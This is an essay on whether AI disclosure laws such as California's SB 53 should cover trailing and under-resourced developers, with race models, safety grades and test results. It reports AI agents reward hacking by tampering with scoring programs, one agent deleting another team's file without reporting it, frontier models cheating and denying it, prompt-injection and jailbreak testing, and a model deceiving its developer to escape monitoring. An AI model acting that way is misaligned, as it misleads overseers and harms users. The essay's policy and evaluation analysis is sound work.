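# Should AI disclosure rules target trailing developers rather than frontier labs?

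## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI disclosure rules are laws that require AI developers to publish safety information about their models or report it to a government. California passed the first American one aimed at catastrophic risks, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. These laws apply mainly to frontier labs, the few companies whose models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and don't cover almost anyone else who builds or alters AI models.

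Disclosure rules are usually aimed at frontier labs on the grounds that dangerous abilities appear first in the strongest models and that the companies behind those models can afford to comply. Others suspect that the greater problem is developers who trail the leaders or have little money. These developers may test less, and they no longer need to train a strong model themselves because other companies give strong models away. Whether the law should shift its focus to them depends partly on how a model is developed and who works on it at each stage.

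### How a model is made, and by whom

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a large network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between those units are numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into six stages, and different companies may carry out different stages.

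First, developers and data workers collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other material. In the second stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the third, post-training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, chosen datasets, and reward it for answers that people prefer. They can also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for advice on chemical weapons. In the fourth stage, engineers turn the model into a product by adding a chat window, web access or filters that block harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is the system built around the model GPT-5. The last two stages are deployment, which makes the system available to users, and monitoring, which continues for as long as people use it.

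Few companies can pay for the computing power that pre-training needs, so legislators have used training compute to decide which models a law covers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The abbreviation often means operations per second, but these laws use the total. SB 53, for instance, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a break, would take about 116 days to reach that total. This kind of legal trigger is called a compute threshold. An entity threshold depends on the size of the company, such as its revenue or research spending, and a use-based rule depends on what people use an AI system for, regardless of who trained it.

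A developer that keeps a model's weights private offers access over the internet, so it can monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who abuse it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. The original developer then loses most of its control, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes monitoring use as often infeasible.

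*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines downstream developers broadly, as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else developed. This includes people who don't change the weights but write software around the model so that it can use tools or work through a long task. A hospital that uses a chatbot exactly as it comes is a user, not a downstream developer. The group is large and was growing fast when the paper was written. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, reportedly hosted over 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of older ones. One reason is that fine-tuning is cheap. In research the paper cites, it typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

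Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it can work even when the stronger model's weights are private. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it helps trailing developers catch up at low cost.

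### The four disclosure duties

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and proposals from American states, the European Union and industry. All nine include a published safety framework and an assessment of each model's risks. Most add incident reports and whistleblower protections. The table gives these four duties in roughly their Californian form.

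| Duty | What it should reveal | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the company tests for catastrophic risks, what it does when it finds one, and how it guards its weights | The public, on the company's website |
| Report on each model (often called a system card) | The model's intended uses, the results of its risk assessments, and how far outside evaluators took part | The public, at or before release |
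| Incident report | Serious events, such as a theft of weights that leads to injury, or a model that deceives its developer in order to escape monitoring | A government office; in California, the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Dangers or violations that the company has not disclosed | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers inside the company |

The first duty leaves the company a lot of freedom. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that SB 53 does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, but the company must follow the framework it publishes. A vague framework is therefore easier to obey than a precise one. The company may also redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or security.

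Incident reports work differently because the public does not see them. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while New York gives 72 hours. California exempts the reports from its public records law and gives the public an anonymised yearly summary instead.

Whistleblower protection exists partly because someone has to check the other three. If a company publishes a plan to test for biological risks and later reports that the tests went well, an outsider has little way of knowing whether the team skipped half of them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's suspicions. In California the protection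 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and a five-person startup may not have such an employee.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in bad policy if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. The wider purpose of disclosure is to ease this dilemma by giving officials evidence. The paper counts the question of which companies to cover among the choices that California still has to make. If disclosure is meant to produce evidence, the answer should depend on which developers hold evidence that governments lack, and these may not be the developers who pose the greatest danger.

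### Two kinds of laggard

People who worry about "laggards" may mean either of two kinds of developer. A trailing developer's best model is clearly less capable than the leaders' models, however much money the developer has. An under-resourced developer has little money or staff for safety work, however capable the model it uses is.

Meta, a very rich company, was a trailing developer until recently. Its Llama 4 model disappointed in 2025, and in July 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that it was still behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *扎克伯格称Meta在AI上落后OpenAI等公司* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Yet Liu's *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Meta expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for the year. If a company with that much money did too little safety work, it would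 be by choice.

On October 12, three months after Zuckerberg's admission, Meta released two models, Wonder and Wonder Full. The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as writing that the new class of models "brings us to the frontier". Wonder Full scored 56 on one outside index, against 58 for the leader, though Liu also quotes early users who found the models worse in practice than their scores. This is awkward for any rule that applies to companies because they trail, since it would have released Meta from its duties at about the time its models became more capable.

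An under-resourced developer can be close to the frontier without training a large model, because open-weight models have become so good. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released one that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). American open models have improved too. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes Meta's Muse Spark Open as the strongest of them by some margin.

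A real example that combines a poor developer with a near-frontier model is harder to document. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot confirmed in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. But the investor Tunguz calls Cursor a $50 billion company, so this example shows only that firms build products this way. Vicuna and Meditron, which Williams and colleagues list as downstream developers, are better examples of developers with little money. University researchers made both by fine-tuning Meta's Llama models, but those models were some way behind the best of their day. Given the prices, small firms that meet both conditions very probably exist, but they are seldom reported on. Even Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 was confirmed by Moonshot in response to reports about what Composer 2 was built on.

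California's legislators considered two kinds of trailing developer in SB 53: smaller companies and those whose models are behind the frontier. The bill's opening findings, which the legal database AGORA reprints in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), give "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as one aim. In a later finding, the legislators distinguish the two kinds, acknowledging that models "developed by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier" may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

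### The claim as a chain of premises

The case for directing disclosure rules at laggards needs something like the following steps:

1. These developers take less care than frontier labs do.
2. Dangerous capability reaches them. The delay is the capability lag, meaning the time between a leader first reaching a capability and a given class of other developers reaching it.
3. Their changes to models weaken the safeguards.
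4. Serious harm follows.
5. A regulator can find them.
6. Disclosure changes what they do.

Steps 1 to 4 concern the danger, and steps 5 and 6 concern the remedy. Someone could accept the first four steps and still reject the rule, for instance because regulators cannot keep track of thousands of developers in many countries. Those four steps would then support some other measure, such as requiring the original developer to make its models harder to alter.

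A chain like this is also weaker than its individual steps suggest. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all six being true would be about 26%. The steps are probably not independent, and the first is not strictly necessary, because even a careful developer might do damage. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards.

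The argument for targeting trailing developers also depends on different claims for the two kinds of developer. A trailing developer that trains its own models, as Meta does, has no borrowed safeguards to weaken, so the case against it depends on carelessness and a short capability lag. For a small firm that modifies an open-weight model, the lag may be little more than the wait for the next release, but it is uncertain how the changes affect the safeguards and whether anyone can find the firm.

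There is also some disagreement about who is responsible for safeguards. Replying to a safety ranking of AI companies, the French developer Mistral argued that businesses deploying an open-weight model decide how to fine-tune it and can build in the controls they need (quoted in Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). If Mistral is right, a law that binds only the original developer does not cover the businesses making those decisions.

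### Instead of frontier labs, or as well as them

The strong form of the claim is that disclosure rules should target trailing developers instead of frontier labs, and the weak form is that they should target both. Even if all six premises hold, they establish only the weak form. The strong form also requires the premise that society would lose little if frontier labs no longer had to disclose anything.

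Nobody appears to defend the strong form in print. The nearest positions would regulate the use of AI. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), proposes regulating harmful uses but not model development. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, favours rules on high-risk applications and disclosure to the people who use models. Both would move duties away from the training of models, but neither singles out developers who are behind or poor. Another a16z piece, *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, argues for exempting small developers, which is close to the opposite of the strong form.

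The strong form has few supporters, for good reasons. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models regulation as a game between firms, warns that rules placed entirely on the firms that adapt models may burden the "little guy" and miss the companies with the most influence over the technology. Fast Company Middle East illustrates a second problem with food safety. If inspectors check only restaurants, large suppliers may relax their own controls and count on the restaurants to catch what they miss. The developer of a general-purpose model could do the same with the companies downstream. Both objections apply much less to the weak form, which keeps the duties on the supplier.

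The weak form of the claim has some conditional support. Williams and colleagues would start with duties on the original developers and add direct duties on downstream developers only where modifications can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

Most organised support is for rules that cover only frontier developers. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed covering only the largest developers, to avoid burdening startups whose models carry little risk, and Anthropic (2026) still limits its proposed duties to very large companies. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law also concerns the most capable systems, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds the practical argument that there are few frontier firms, so the state can monitor what they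 do without a large increase in its capacity.

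## Whether trailing developers take less care

The case for targeting trailing developers assumes that they take less care than frontier labs. A theoretical reason to expect this is that safety work takes time, so a company that skips it may catch up sooner. Several organisations have graded or tested the larger AI companies, including some that trail, but much less is known about small firms.

### A race with one winner

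*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this reasoning into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions have no direct effect because the losers never finish.

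Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. We can find out how careful the leader will be by asking when the follower would try to overtake it.

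1. If the leader wins with safety s, the follower gets 1 − e when the leader's AI works and 0 when it doesn't. On average that is s(1 − e).
2. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below s − Δ. Its average payoff is then about s − Δ.
3. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

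The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. They don't state the follower's level of safety, but it follows from the scores. The leader would add precautions if it could afford to, so the follower must be close enough to win if it did. Below the cap, that puts the follower's safety at s − Δ. With a gap of 0.3, the results are:

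| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 / 1 = 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |

The 40% is a best case, because when enmity is below 1 the game also has equilibria where both teams are less careful than this. An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither team gains by changing its own choice alone.

In the paper's model, the follower does take less care than the leader, but it loses the race. All of the danger therefore comes from the leader, who takes less care when the follower is closer. If the capability gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 at an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Adding teams also raises the chance of disaster, because the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the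 paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

The paper also covers a case in which each team knows only its own capability. More capable teams then take more care, and only weak teams take large risks. This is closer to the popular view that trailing developers are careless. But the most capable team still wins, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak.

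### Adding a law to the race

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include regulation, but a legal minimum level of safety is easy to add. The modified model gives more support for regulating followers than the original does. Suppose a law requires safety of at least 0.5 in the example with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, where the chance of disaster is 70% without any law.

If the law binds only the leader, the follower can overtake with safety just below 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to about 80%. If it binds only the follower, the follower can't go below 0.5, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.8 and still win, which cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. A law that binds both teams also gives 20%. A rule for the leader alone can still help if it is strict enough. With a minimum of 0.9, the follower would win with safety of almost 0.6, and the chance of disaster would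 be about 40%.

So there is a theoretical argument for covering any rival close enough to overtake the leader, but it doesn't extend to a startup with no prospect of doing so. It also gives only limited support to rules for trailing developers, because a frontier lab's nearest rival is often another frontier lab, which laws such as SB 53 already cover.

SB 53 also sets no minimum level of strictness, because each company decides how strict its own framework is. In the race model, some kinds of disclosure even do harm, because teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the average chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. This harm is probably a minor worry for the present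 laws, since AI companies already advertise their models' scores on capability tests.

### Where the race model fails

The weakest assumption is that there is a single winner. Many companies release AI models of different strengths within months of each other, and people use them side by side, so a trailing developer's model can do harm without being first at anything. If both teams in the example with an enmity of 0.5 finished their AI, and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − (0.6 × 0.3), or 82%, and the follower would be more dangerous than the leader. This is only an illustration, because the safety levels come from a game in which second place is worth little, and a company that can make good money in second place has less reason to skimp on safety.

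*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a large enough advantage for the winner removes the value of waiting before a risky and irreversible step, however bad the shared catastrophe would be. In standard investment theory, competitors should wait before such a step, and the more harm a mistake would do, the longer they should wait. How much care trailing developers take therefore depends largely on whether they think they are competing for such an advantage, and a firm that sells a customer-service chatbot presumably doesn't think it is.

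Another assumption concerns who a disaster harms. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, Armstrong and colleagues set every firm's payoff from a disaster at zero, which implies that it hurts all of them equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race of many rounds in which developers who ignore safety procedures save money and move faster each round, but bear the risk themselves. Real harms fall between the two. A chatbot that gives a customer bad advice mostly damages its own developer's reputation, while help with a biological weapon could hurt anyone.

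The race model also leaves out the commercial benefits of safety work. Some of this work makes a product better. Customers don't want a coding agent that deletes their files, for example, and a trailing developer has as much reason as a leader to prevent that. Theory can't establish how these incentives balance, which is a reason to look at what companies do.

### What companies do and publish

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a voluntary company survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

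| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
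| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The three frontier labs average 2.32 and the other six average 0.75, so on this measure trailing developers take less care. The gap has also grown. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covered five of the six trailing companies, which averaged 1.08. The same five now average 0.84, while Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66. Part of the drop could come from changes in the test, which now has nine indicators for current harms instead of seven.

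The ranking within the trailing group is harder to explain by money or capability. Z.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet it scored above xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Z.ai and Alibaba also did better than Meta on current harms. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and they found no procedure there for using worrying test results to decide whether to release a model.

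Some of these grades also measure publication more than care. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and a company that tests its models thoroughly but says little about it will get a poor grade. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. The leaders were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. If the law makes one group publish and not the other, a gap in publication is weaker evidence of how careful each would be under the same rules.

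The leaders' grades are also mediocre. None of the nine companies got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more powerful AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is roughly what the race model predicts for a leader with rivals close behind, but it is weak evidence about trailing developers in particular, because the rivals that worry Anthropic most may well be OpenAI and Google.

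*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a different picture. The index measures what companies reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average score was 40 out of 100, down markedly from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Some of that fall may have occurred because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy.

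IBM came first in this index, although its Granite models are not among the most capable, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last. So a developer can be well behind the frontier and still be the most open about its work. But openness about training data or energy use, which the index rewards, has little to do with whether a company tests whether its models can help with weapons, so IBM's result doesn't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

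### How the models behave under test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has taken the more direct approach of testing several Chinese open-weight models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded what was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and ran it on its own servers. It compared the model's safeguards with those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as the public could use them.

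The results varied a lot by subject. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks that CAISI wrote. It still refused most of them when the testers added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused when they gave it ten tasks, without openly malicious wording, that involved building working attacks on a browser's software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

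CAISI also tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was working with. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. An automated system that tailored attacks to the model eventually succeeded. It needed more attempts than it did against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American closed models. A developer that had ignored safety would be unlikely to get these results. But Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards or hijacking, so buyers had to rely on a foreign government's tests.

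There are two reasons not to attribute the whole gap to carelessness. First, CAISI tested the American models with their companies' outside filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only the refusals that Z.ai had trained into it. This is a fair test of what someone can do with downloaded weights, but it leaves out any filters on Z.ai's own service, so the comparison partly reflects the decision to release the weights. A developer can make that decision for reasons other than carelessness and still work hard on safety, though one could call the decision itself careless, especially as users can remove a model's trained refusals. Second, CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, although its praise for GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggests that it reports favourable results too.

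The findings on Moonshot's Kimi K3 are more worrying. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by American testers and the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The assessment doesn't show whether American models would have refused the same work, because the testers had turned off those models' outside filters to measure their full ability.

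Chinese testers have found that their own country's models differ in risk. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese research institute, published risk ratings for two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of the published results don't identify the model. But only one model was rated "controllable" and every company had at least two in the test, so at least one company released models with different ratings.

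The same pattern shows up in tests of whether AI agents cheat. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It cheats, or "reward hacks", when it makes the task look finished without properly doing it, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. Gray Swan, an American AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a cheating test of 20 models, with 25 scenarios across 11 software environments and five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent meant to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

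| Model or group | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and the open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). So far this fits the premise that trailing developers take less care.

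The worst result, though, came from a model made by Google, a frontier lab that ranked third in the safety index. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller, cheaper models, cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, the best of its newer ones. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. These differences within a single company are larger than many of the differences between companies. Companies may give most of their attention to their flagship models. Because the test measures only the result, it is also possible that a company took equal care over each model and the training worked better on some of them. In either case, a law that requires one safety framework from each company would not reveal the difference, while a report on each model could.

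Nvidia is another awkward case because it has ample resources. Its open-weight models did badly on cheating, and one of them, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, did worse still on a separate test of hidden malicious instructions. Attackers succeeded against it 94.3% of the time, apparently when they had 15 tries. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test, so a company's rank depends a good deal on which kind of safety is measured.

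The cheating figures are also imprecise. Plausible values for Opus 5.5 run from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little. An error of that size would not close the gap with Grok, however. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A low score on Gray Swan's tasks doesn't mean a model behaves well everywhere. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five frontier models given cyber tasks by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. Agents from frontier labs also caused several real breaches in 2026. The tests support the view that leading labs' best models behave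 better than most trailing developers' models, but not that they behave well enough to need no oversight.

### Startups and fine-tuners

Almost everything above concerns companies that train their own large models, but the claim also covers under-resourced developers, such as a ten-person startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model. The safety index covers nine companies and the transparency index covers 13, while *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. Many of these are probably experiments or copies that nobody uses, but even if only one in a hundred had real users, that would be more than 1,000 models.

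Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that two fairly small companies submitted reports on their own models for the transparency index: Writer, which sells AI writing tools to businesses, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and three others did not, so the researchers had to write their reports for them. A small developer can therefore document its work when asked. But Writer and AI21 Labs train their own models and sell to large businesses, whose purchasing departments ask a lot of questions, so they may not resemble a typical fine-tuner.

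Broader surveys don't show whether trailing developers take less care. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but that progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI. Such a policy may not cover testing, and a bank that uses a chatbot can adopt one as easily as a startup that modifies a model.

The evidence on trailing developers also may not apply to startups that adapt another company's model. In the race model, developers take less care because they hope to overtake the leader, and a startup adapting a model for dentists has no such hope. If it takes less care, cost is the more likely reason. Suppose a proper round of safety tests cost $100,000. That would be a tenth of the budget of a startup with $1 million, but a tiny expense for OpenAI. But the startup begins with a model that another company has already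 tested and trained to refuse some requests. It could do very little safety work and still offer a fairly safe product, as long as its changes left those refusals intact.

Better evidence would not be expensive to collect. A researcher could draw a random sample of the more popular Qwen derivatives and count how many of their pages report a safety test run after the modification. A short questionnaire could ask startups whether any employee is responsible for safety and whether a test result has ever delayed a release. Without such data, the belief that under-resourced developers take less care is mostly inferred from their small budgets. It may well be correct, but there is much less evidence for it than for the same belief about xAI or DeepSeek.

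## How quickly capabilities reach trailing developers

A careless developer can do serious damage only if its models are capable of it. The case for regulating trailing developers therefore depends partly on how soon their models gain the abilities that worry people, such as hacking. On most recent measures, the best open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a startup that builds on them has to wait no longer than that for similar capabilities.

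### How a capability spreads

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with less computing power, and rivals often learn about them from published papers or from staff who change jobs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of how fast this happens. The research group Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the annual fall was about fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) put it at about threefold, but that estimate started from the price of running models and Epoch AI's from the compute used to train them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

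Cheaper hardware lets a developer buy more computation for the same money, but this is a slower route to catching up. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing.

Distillation can be quicker than either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on the outputs of its own, much stronger R1 model. This version, which has about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, according to Epoch AI data. Alibaba's own Qwen2.5 model of that size, released four months earlier, scored 47%. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, the difference was only four points. Because distillation needs so little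 computation, it may also fall outside laws based on training compute.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can immediately run the model and build on it, as the coding company Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. OpenAI released GPT-5, its best model at the time, in August 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later, in January 2026, and it scores almost as high on Epoch AI's index of overall capability (148, compared with 150 for GPT-5). Cursor didn't have to repeat Moonshot's training, which Epoch AI estimates took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Startups without suitable chips can also build on open-weight models, because companies such as Fireworks run them for customers.

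### Why the leaders stay ahead

A trailing developer can catch up with an old capability and still be behind, because efficiency gains in training also help the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of these gains. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leaders, gets better performance for the money it already spends.

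Suppose a capability needs 3 × 10^26 operations today, and the requirement falls threefold a year. A leader that can use 10^26 operations will reach it after one year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has to wait for the requirement to fall another tenfold, to 10^25, which takes log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 more years. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute will reach the capability about 4.2 years after the leader.

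By the time the second developer reaches the capability, the leader's original budget buys ten times as much computation as the capability then needs, and the leader has presumably used it to build something better. Faster progress would shorten the lag without reducing this tenfold advantage, so a short lag doesn't mean that the gap in ability is small.

The newest estimate puts the fall in costs at much more than threefold. Roodman and Bye calculated how the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill changed over the last three years. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The table shows the same calculation using each estimate.

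| Estimate | What is falling | Fall per year | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Training compute for a given performance | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model, from better algorithms alone | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Amodei | Compute needed, from better algorithms | 4-fold | 1.7 years |
| Roodman and Bye | Price of a given score | 13-fold | 11 months |

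The last row probably overstates how fast training gets cheaper, because prices include profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a given score, and only half as fast two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of five to ten a year, but only the threefold improvement remained after they adjusted for competition and cheaper hardware. Price is still the relevant measure for a startup that runs other companies' models and never trains its own.

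Trailing developers have caught up faster than the estimates for training suggest. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 in under six months. It used about an eleventh of the training compute, based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative. This is an imperfect measure of progress because some companies use compute much more efficiently than others. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models came out within three weeks of each other with similar scores, although Grok 4 had used roughly 100 times as much compute, also on a speculative estimate. A follower can also save a lot of effort by copying methods the leader has already shown to work.

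### Measuring the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. Researchers choose the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores, which lets them compare models that have taken different tests.

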